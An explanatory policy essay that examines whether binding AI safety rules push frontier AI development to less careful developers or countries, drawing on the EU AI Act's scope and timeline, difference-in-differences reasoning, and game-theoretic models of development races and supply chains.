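# Does safety regulation push frontier AI development to less careful developers?

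## What the claim says and what would show it

A common objection to binding AI safety rules (legal duties backed by penalties) is that they do little to stop dangerous development, because the work moves to less careful countries or companies. People who make this displacement argument mostly mean rules for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

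OpenAI put a version of the argument to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills introduced by state legislators so far that year, and listed an "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's strategic advantages. The company argued that the burden of state laws would fall on American companies, because states can enforce the laws more easily against them than against Chinese companies. It asked for federal protection from state rules on frontier model security. Fortune (2025) noted that this was a change of tone, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for AI regulation many times before.

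Nagrath (2026) applied the same reasoning to Europe in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written in September for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Nagrath argues that the European Union's AI Act imposes costs on American firms because they supply most of Europe's AI, while Chinese firms sell little there and can spend the money on catching up.

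Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all of this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He says the case for sacrificing oversight depends on three premises, each of which he thinks is false: that a head start in AI lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting there first makes a country safer on balance. Both OpenAI and Abiri say America's lead over China is short and shrinking. OpenAI concludes that the country must not delay, while Abiri concludes that a lead of a few months is not worth giving up oversight for.

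### Moving, switching and falling behind

In its letter, OpenAI was worried about losing ground to a rival that stays where it is. Abiri reads the letter as warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but it contains no such prediction. Regulatory arbitrage normally means arranging one's business so that laxer rules apply, and a Chinese developer that California's laws never covered has not done that. Abiri's mistake is easy to make because "displacement" covers at least three different events, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

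Relocation means that a developer moves its headquarters, staff, chips or training runs to another jurisdiction. A Paris laboratory that transfers its training team to Dubai to escape a testing duty has relocated. Substitution means that customers or investors switch from a regulated developer to an unregulated one, without any developer moving. For example, a Munich insurer might drop its regulated supplier and run a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Loss of lead means that a regulated developer slows and an unregulated rival narrows the gap. If mandatory tests delay an American company's next model by three months, a Chinese rival that was eight months behind is now five months behind, even if it works no faster than before.

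Relocation would show up in company registers, payrolls and the locations of data centres. Substitution would show up in market shares and funding rounds, and loss of lead in release dates and test scores. OpenAI and Nagrath both describe loss of lead, so a count of companies that have left California or Europe would neither confirm nor refute their claims.

Companies do sometimes talk about actual relocation. In April 2025 OpenAI told the British government that developers decide where to train models partly by "ease of compliance", but the submission, which Abiri quotes, was about copyright, not safety. The same year Anthropic, another frontier developer, warned the White House that a shortage of energy might force American developers to relocate overseas.

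A company can keep a product out of a market without moving its development. Suppose a Californian company launches a chatbot everywhere except the EU. The same staff trained it on the same chips in the same place as they would have without any European law. Europeans have lost access to the chatbot, and the company has shown that it finds the rule costly or uncertain. Withholding the chatbot leads to substitution only if Europeans use another developer's model instead, and it affects safety only if that developer is less careful.

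European law also distinguishes between building a model and selling it. The EU AI Act covers models placed on the EU market but not the research, development and prototyping before that point, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. However, Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act.

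### Five steps, any of which can fail

For a safety rule to backfire in the way its opponents describe, five things have to happen:

1. The rule costs the developer something, in money, time or freedom of action.
2. Because of that cost, there is less of the regulated activity at home.
3. The lost activity reappears somewhere the rule does not reach.
4. The developers who take it up are less careful.
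5. The risk they add exceeds the safety that the rule gained at home.

A safety law costs companies little if it requires what they already do, and American states have ended up with roughly this kind of law. CSIS, a Washington research centre, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the heaviest state proposals failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A stricter law may also cost companies little if nobody is there to enforce it. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers over those models began.

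Nagrath emphasizes fines, which under the AI Act can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to the practices the Act bans outright. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Nagrath uses the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025. Seven percent of that is $19.7 billion and 3 percent is about $8.5 billion, while Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. Even the smaller fine would hurt, but a company that complies pays neither, so the maximum fine is a poor measure of what the law costs.

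At the other extreme, Abiri argues that good rules make companies faster, but his examples are weaker than he suggests. IBM reported that data-provenance standards cut the time it needs to clear third-party data by 58 percent, but that is a benefit of better record-keeping, not of a legal duty backed by penalties. Britain's financial regulator shortened authorisation by 40 percent for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme. The sandbox is an easier route through regulation for firms that apply and are accepted, so its success is little evidence of how much the ordinary route burdens other firms.

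A rule can also be expensive without reducing or shifting development. Documenting a model costs about the same whether the company trained it for one month or six, so a developer that stays in business has little reason to train less, even though its profits fall. A mandatory test before release is different because it delays the product itself.

If activity does fall, it may disappear rather than move elsewhere. The leakage rate is the share of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere. If a rule cuts training at home by 20 units and causes 5 extra units abroad, the leakage rate is 25 percent, and the other 15 units don't happen anywhere. Opponents of regulation tend to talk as if the rate were always 100 percent, which would require every shelved project to cause another developer to start one it otherwise wouldn't have.

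The claim also depends on whether the developers who take up the work are less careful. The United States is no longer free of rules, since California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, although CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of risk than any of them. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. That delay may not be typical, because he also says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. But much of the Chinese regime concerns political content, and a developer can satisfy the rules without testing whether its model helps someone build a weapon. OpenAI argues more directly about care in its letter, saying that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily explain how to commit identity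 fraud and other illicit acts. OpenAI is a competitor, but outsiders can measure whether this is true.

The last step is a matter of arithmetic, and people usually skip it. Imagine that home developers do 100 units of work, each carrying a risk of 1. A rule brings the risk of each remaining unit down to 0.8 and drives away 10 units, half of which reappear abroad. Risk at home falls from 100 to 90 × 0.8 = 72, a gain of 28. The 5 units abroad wipe out that gain only if each carries a risk of more than 5.6. If the rule had made the remaining work no safer at all, the gain would be 10 and the break-even point would be 2. In general the rule backfires when

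L × D × r(abroad) > Q × r(before) − (Q − D) × r(after)

where Q is the original amount of work at home, D the amount driven away, L the leakage rate, and r the risk per unit: abroad, at home before the rule, and at home after it. A leaky rule can still reduce total risk, provided it makes the work that stays a good deal safer. A rule that makes the remaining work no safer has less room for error. If all the lost work reappears abroad, it does harm as soon as the developers there are any riskier than those at home; if a quarter reappears, they have to be more than four times as risky.

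The sum assumes that risk adds up unit by unit. Somebody who fears a single catastrophic system can fairly object that the danger depends on who builds it first and how carefully, so losing the lead can be dangerous even when the leakage rate is zero. To support that objection, they would need evidence about the order in which developers reach the frontier, rather than about how much work happens where.

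### The AI Act as a test case

Most attempts to test the claim on AI itself use the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council agreed on it in December 2023, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The rest of the timetable below comes from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

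| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
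| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The chapter of the Act most relevant to frontier developers covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models usable for many tasks. It applies to any provider whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every such provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.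 The assessment includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The Commission can also designate models by decision. The threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold. Nagrath cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed it, of which 7 are American and 1 is European. By that count, Europe has only one developer of this size that could leave, which makes relocation hard to study.

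The Commission could not fine providers during their first year under the rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the day after the powers took effect, that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

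Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed by a year or more the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. One reason was that companies had no technical standards to work from. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

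### What Europe would have looked like without the law

If European AI companies fall further behind American ones after the Act, that alone won't show that the Act is responsible, because nobody can observe how Europe would have done without it. This counterfactual problem is severe here because Europe was already behind. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the gap mainly to fragmented and shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. All of these would have kept holding Europe back with or without an AI law.

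Economists have two standard ways to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated group over the same period. Suppose investors fund 100 AI start-ups in the EU before a law and 120 after it, while the number in a comparison group of countries without the law goes from 100 to 150. The EU number rose by 20 and the comparison number by 50, so the estimated effect of the law is 20 − 50 = −30 start-ups. This estimate is right only if both numbers would have risen by the same amount without the law. To support that assumption, researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the law.

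That is a strong assumption for the AI Act. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the Act was proposed but before it entered into force, and set off an investment boom. If the boom favoured American companies for reasons unrelated to the Act, such as deeper capital markets, the estimate of the Act's harm would wrongly include that difference.

Synthetic control partly addresses this problem by building a comparison group instead of picking one. The researcher weights countries without the law, perhaps 60 percent Britain, 25 percent Canada and 15 percent Switzerland, so that the blend matches Europe's record before the law as closely as possible. The gap between Europe and the blend after the law is the estimate of the law's effect. To test the estimate, the researcher repeats the exercise for each of the other countries as though it had passed the law. If many of them show gaps just as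 wide, the European one is probably noise. The method needs a long record from before the law, and large language models are too new to have much of one.

Displacement distorts the results of both methods. If ten start-ups leave the EU for the comparison countries, the European count falls by 10, the other count rises by 10, and difference-in-differences gives an estimate of −20, although the EU lost only 10. Companies may instead apply EU rules worldwide, because they want the EU market and one product is cheaper than two. This response, which lawyers call the Brussels effect, makes the estimate too small because the law also affects the comparison group. Even an unbiased estimate would measure only the drop in the EU. Establishing displacement also requires finding the missing activity elsewhere and showing that it would not have been there anyway.

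Both methods also need a date on which the law began, and the AI Act has at least five possible ones. Investors who read the proposal in April 2021 could have changed their plans then, more than three years before the Act was in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* also describes a voluntary "AI Pact" that invites companies to comply with key duties early, during the transition. A study that uses August 2025 as the start date counts all these reactions as happening before the law, and so understates the law's effect. If the study uses April 2021 instead, the "after" period includes years in which no company had any duty under the Act, and it begins with a draft that had no chapter on general-purpose models.

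Anticipation can also have the opposite effect. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 got two more years to comply, which gave them a reason to release early, so a dip in releases afterwards might reflect only timing. From November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, companies could also act on the expectation that the high-risk duties would be delayed. Those duties still do not apply, so any effect researchers have found from them so far comes from anticipation.

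## What formal models predict

Rearranging the condition for backfiring gives the change in total risk that a rule causes:

change in risk = (Q − D) × r(after) + L × D × r(abroad) − Q × r(before)

As before, Q is the original amount of work at home, D is the amount the rule drives away, L is the leakage rate and r is the risk per unit. A negative result means the rule made the world safer.

In the earlier example, 100 units of work at home each carried a risk of 1, and a rule drove away 10 units, half of which reappeared abroad. Suppose each unit abroad now carries a risk of 3, so the 5 that reappear add 15. A strong rule that cuts the risk of the remaining work to 0.8 per unit again leaves a risk of 72 at home, and the total falls from 100 to 87. A weak rule that cuts it only to 0.98 per unit leaves 88.2 at home, and the total rises to 103.2.

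Leakage and carelessness abroad matter only through their product, L × r(abroad), which here is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The strong rule does net harm if this product exceeds 2.8, and the weak rule does if it exceeds 1.18. If all the lost work reappeared abroad, the weak rule would therefore do net harm if foreign developers were more than 18 percent riskier than domestic developers had been before the rule, and the strong rule would if they were more than 2.8 times as risky.

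The comparison is a little unfair to weak rules, because a rule that asks for less usually drives away less. The break-even product is

r(after) + (Q ÷ D) × (r(before) − r(after))

so a small D gives a rule a lot of room. If the weak rule drove away 1 unit instead of 10, its break-even product would be 2.98, and it would lower total risk by about 1.5. The rules to worry about are those that cost developers a lot and buy little safety.

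A bigger gap in the sum is that r(abroad) never changes. Suppose foreign developers were already doing 100 units of work at a risk of 3 each, for a total of 300. If the rule at home made them just over 1 percent more careful, perhaps because they want to sell in the regulated market, that would cancel the weak rule's harm. If it made them a little over 4 percent less careful, because they saw a chance to overtake, that would cancel the strong rule's benefit. Small reactions by developers who were already abroad can therefore outweigh the effect of work moving there. The sum also leaves out who wins the race, which is what game theorists have mostly studied.

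### When it matters who is first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

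The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. The algebra is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε of risk in the one case out of n (the number of teams) in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher n) or they dislike each other more (higher e), and more when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting (higher μ).

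With maximum enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this depends on the best-placed team always winning. When luck matters more, the race is safer if all teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

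In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33 percent. A rule that leads an extra developer to start up abroad could therefore add risk even if the newcomer is as careful as everyone else, while a rule that makes one developer drop out could reduce it. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race.

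Their paper does not consider a law that binds only one team, the case that worries OpenAI and Nagrath, but its model is simple enough to extend to that case. In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities and have maximum enmity, a leader whose capability is 0.2 higher chooses a safety level of 0.2 when there is no law. At any higher level, the rival could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The table shows who wins this race, and the chance of disaster, under different legal minimums.

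| Minimum safety level | Leader ahead by 0.2 | Leader ahead by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader wins, 80% | Leader wins, 40% |
| 0.3 for the leader only | Rival wins, 90% | Leader wins, 40% |
| 1 for the leader only | Rival wins, 20% | Rival wins, 60% |
| 0.3 for both | Leader wins, 50% | Leader wins, 10% |

In this example, any minimum that forces the leader to be safer than it would choose to be makes it lose the race, as opponents of unilateral rules fear. But losing the race does not always make disaster more likely. In the close race, a minimum of 0.3 raises the chance of disaster because the rival has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to win. A minimum of 1 lowers the chance from 80 to 20 percent because the rival can win with a safety level of almost 0.8. With the longer lead, a minimum of 1 makes disaster more likely, since the leader was already fairly careful and the rival has to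 give up most of its precautions to catch up. The leader can meet any minimum up to 0.6 in that case without losing.

The reassuring 20 percent figure in the table depends on the rival fearing disaster as much as the leader does, and so cutting safety only as much as it must. A rival that didn't care about disaster would cut safety entirely. The last row doesn't have this weakness, because a minimum that binds both teams stops the rival from undercutting and lets the leader be safer than the law requires.

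When a leader slows down, its lead also shrinks, and the models disagree about whether that raises the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a smaller lead is always more dangerous, unless it is still long enough for complete safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn before they deploy a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. So whether losing some of a lead is dangerous depends partly on how hostile the rivals are, and nobody has a good measure of that for the United States and China.

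*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning by racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, with no risk of catastrophe but a lower chance of getting there first, so the pause works more like a very strict safety rule than a ban. Depending on how far ahead the leader is and how bad a catastrophe would be, the states both pause, both race, or face a problem of trust in which each would pause if it were sure the other would. In a fourth outcome, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

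Subversion, in which only the laggard races, can carry a much lower risk of catastrophe than a race between both states, even though it resembles the outcome the displacement argument predicts. Suppose the winner takes everything, the capability gap is 0.3, and the race is fairly predictable (the paper's uncertainty parameter is 0.1). If both states race, the leader wins 95 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, whoever wins. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 5 to 18 percent, but catastrophe is possible only when it wins, so the total chance of catastrophe falls to 2.7 percent. However, the model assumes that anyone who races runs the same 15 percent risk, so it can't show how much worse a unilateral pause would be if the rival were far more reckless.

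The races in these models all have a finish line or a decisive moment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first is not always an advantage. Companies that come later can build on the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear. If the advantage of being first is weak, companies have less reason to skimp on safety and lose less when a rule slows them down. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, finds that existing models largely concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races, and that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation.

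### When regulating a race makes it worse

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models regulation directly. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy is earning the most instead of calculating the best one. Teams race through development rounds towards a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe team saves the money and works at a higher speed s. The more often it skips precautions, the more likely it is to lose everything, up to a probability p if it always skips them.

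If the race is short, the prize dwarfs anything the teams can earn along the way, and two conditions decide the outcome. When both teams are safe, each gets half the prize. When both are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so being safe can be better for everyone and still die out. Against one safe opponent and one unsafe opponent, a safe team collects half a prize and then nothing. An unsafe team collects a whole prize and then half of one, three times as much before allowing for its speed and its risk. Safe behaviour spreads only if

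p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is above 78 percent, teams learn to be safe without any law. Between 33 and 78 percent, they cut corners even though they would all be better off being safe, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, they are all better off cutting corners, and a law that forces them to be safe makes them worse off.

Few governments would accept that last result for frontier AI, and the model doesn't justify it there, because it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average benefits of the competing teams. In the main version only the unsafe team suffers the setback, and in an extension the participants share it. A company might reasonably take a 30 percent chance of ruining itself, but not a 30 percent chance of releasing something that injures the public.

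In long races, by contrast, the prize is far off, so teams depend on what they earn each round, and safe strategies tend to prevail. When risk is fairly low, these teams are more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise welfare. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

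The model does not include national borders. Every unsafe team has the same chance of being caught by a regulator, so no team can escape by being based elsewhere. One result is still relevant to national laws. As the number of teams grows, regulation helps across a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and in a short race that team wins. By the same logic, a national law that covers nine out of ten developers could fail in a short race because of the tenth. It would do better in a long race, where safe teams can earn enough to keep going.

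### A weak rule on the last company in the chain

A rule can also reduce safety with no race and no foreign rival. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a supply chain with a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. They move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
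2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises the safety further or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

In the paper's simplest example, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, the product's final safety level is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

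Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the market was already providing. The generalist can then stop spending on safety. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, at a cost of about 0.240, but it stays in business because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

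Without the legal minimum, the generalist couldn't have done this, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and the product would have sold for less. The minimum guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference. With an equal split of the revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum is "weak" if it is below the level of safety that the companies would have reached anyway, and a minimum above that level can't backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum backfires.

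A rule that binds both companies can raise both their profits. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, and the revenue doubles to 1. Each makes a profit of 0.25, a third more than with no rule, and the product is twice as safe. The companies could not have reached this outcome by an agreement without legal force, because once the generalist had delivered its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised, and the generalist would have foreseen this.

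This favorable result depends on customers paying more for safer products. A hospital buying diagnostic software may do so, but Askell and colleagues argue that buyers of AI systems often can't tell how safe they are, and that companies have too little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. Those people would include anyone hurt by a weapon that a model helped someone build.

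Laufer and colleagues' model describes a supply chain, not countries. No developer in it relocates and no customer switches to an unregulated supplier, so it is not evidence that safety rules drive development abroad. It does count against the popular compromise of regulating the uses of AI but not the underlying models. The AI Act is currently closer to the reverse, because its duties for general-purpose models already apply and those for high-risk uses do not. In the paper's numerical example with three specialists, setting a minimum safety level for the generalist alone made all three products slightly safer.

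### Three older predictions about strict rules

Economists and political scientists debated the effects of strict rules, mostly on pollution, long before frontier AI developers existed. Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, took the most optimistic position. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), he and van der Linde argued that "properly crafted" environmental standards can trigger innovations that offset the cost of complying. If AI safety rules had the same effect, the regulated developer would not fall behind, and little or no activity would move elsewhere.

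The name "Porter hypothesis" covers three claims of very different strength, which Jaffe and Palmer distinguished in 1997 and Lanoie and Ambec set out in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*. In the weak version, regulation stimulates some environmental innovation, which is easy to believe but doesn't help a company compete. In the narrow version, flexible rules give companies more incentive to innovate than rules that prescribe a technology. The strong version is the only one in which the savings from innovation exceed the cost of compliance. Abiri's argument that good rules make AI companies faster depends on something like the strong version.

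The strong version of Porter's hypothesis requires companies to have overlooked profitable improvements until regulation prompted them to look, and economists were sceptical from the start. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied to Porter in the same issue of the journal. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they cited official figures for 1992 that put American spending on pollution control at $102 billion and the offsetting savings at less than $2 billion. Porter could answer that such figures miss better products and new methods that arrive later. But those gains would have difficulty closing a gap of fifty to one, and later studies of the strong version have had mixed results. Frontier developers watch their costs and face strong competition, so they seem unlikely to have missed many profitable improvements. A safety test might still pay for itself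 by catching a fault before customers do.

The most pessimistic prediction is a race to the bottom between governments rather than developers, in which each government weakens its rules to attract or keep companies. Americans sometimes call it the Delaware effect, after the state where many companies based elsewhere choose to incorporate. If it happened, a strict rule in one country would be followed by laxer rules in others, and r(abroad) would rise even for developers who had never considered moving.

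Governments will race to the bottom on safety rules only if companies can escape a duty by moving and governments want the companies more than they fear the damage. The second condition may be especially easy to meet in AI, because the country that hosts a developer gets the tax revenue and jobs, while a dangerous model could cause harm anywhere. Researchers haven't settled whether such a race is likely, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the question for further study. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult outside the borders of a sovereign state. Where governments can't make binding agreements, the leader may have to offer its rivals something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in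 which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

In the 1990s, David Vogel, a professor at Berkeley, described standards rising rather than falling, which he called the California effect. California adopted strict environmental standards, and other states eventually followed. The evidence that this happens across national borders is limited to some sectors. The Brussels effect is the European counterpart.

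The California effect requires a market too large to abandon, a product that is expensive to make in two versions, and a rule that applies to whatever is sold in that market. California's limits on car exhaust apply to every car sold in the state, wherever it was built, whereas a factory can escape a limit on its emissions by moving to another country. AI rules can take either form. If a country requires a licence for training runs on its territory, developers have a reason to train elsewhere. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models offered in Europe, so a Paris laboratory that moves its training team to Dubai still has to meet them if it wants to keep its European customers.

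## Whether frontier developers can leave, and what they did after threatening to

Moving lets a company escape a rule only if the rule depends on where the company is. The table compares the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which depend on where a developer sells a model, with a hypothetical EU law requiring a licence for every large training run on EU territory.

| What the developer does | AI Act's duties for models | Imaginary training licence |
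|---|---|---|
| Trains in Paris, sells in the EU | Apply | Required |
| Trains in Paris, sells only outside the EU | Mostly don't apply | Required |
| Trains in Dubai, sells in the EU | Apply | Not required |
| Trains in Dubai, sells only outside the EU | Mostly don't apply | Not required |

A developer can escape the Act only by giving up its European customers, and if it does that, it doesn't need to leave Paris.

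Rules that apply to sales are harder to avoid, but if every large market sets its own conditions, a developer has to satisfy all of them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies have to trade off the risks of regulatory arbitrage and such fragmentation against each other.

### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU AI Act can cover a foreign company even if its software never leaves its home country, provided that people in the EU use what the software produces. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of the draft Act, gives the example of a company outside the EU that uses AI to assess medical risks for a European insurer.

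That provision covers AI systems, meaning finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them. A model comes under the Act when its developer places it on the EU market, which the European Commission interprets broadly in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a developer can place a model on the market by offering it through a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app or a public download site, even for free. Using a model only internally can also count if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. This is why the word "mostly" appears in the table.

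A developer can't avoid the duties by selling through a middleman either. If a company in Singapore builds the developer's model into a product and sells that product in Germany, the Commission generally treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer clearly excluded such use. To withdraw fully from Europe, a developer would therefore have to turn away European customers and forbid customers elsewhere to sell on to Europe.

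Some duties begin before a model is finished. Freshfields explain that the Commission counts a model's life from its first large training run, and that a developer that can foresee its model crossing the threshold for systemic risk may have to notify the Commission during training. These rules apply wherever the chips are located.

### What leaving the European market would cost

A developer that leaves the EU loses its revenue there and saves the cost of serving EU customers, but saves almost nothing on training because it still needs the same model for everybody else. A hypothetical developer with worldwide revenue of €10 billion might earn €2 billion of it in the EU. If half of that €2 billion pays for running the models and supporting EU customers, leaving would cost the developer €1 billion a year. Leaving would make sense only if complying with the Act cost more than that.

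The maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be €300 million in this example. On these assumptions, a developer that earned more than 6 percent of its revenue in the EU would lose more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine every year. But it couldn't rely on paying fines to stay in the market, because the Commission can also restrict a model's access to it.

Frontier developers seem to need European revenue. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic count on it to help pay for training runs and data centres, and that the American market alone might not cover the cost, but it gives no figures. *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply.

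A small developer with few European customers has more reason to leave, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on sales. Siegmann and Anderljung expected higher barriers to hurt smaller companies most, and thought some suppliers would launch elsewhere first. Withholding a single product for a few months also costs far less than leaving, so a company that is unwilling to leave Europe may still not offer all its products there.

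### One version for the world, or two

A developer that stays in Europe must also decide whether to sell its EU-compliant version worldwide or build another version for the rest of the world. Anu Bradford named the first outcome the Brussels effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung set out five conditions that make the effect more likely:

- The EU market is large enough that companies don't want to abandon it.
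- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying if compliance makes the product somewhat dearer or worse.
- Maintaining two versions is expensive.

Under the last condition, a company will sell one version if it saves more money by not maintaining a second than it loses by selling the compliant version outside Europe. For example, if a second version would cost €40 million a year, and selling the compliant one elsewhere would lose the company €25 million in sales, it makes €15 million more by selling one version. Gmeiner (2026) points out in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* that building two versions doesn't have to be technically impossible, only considerably more expensive.

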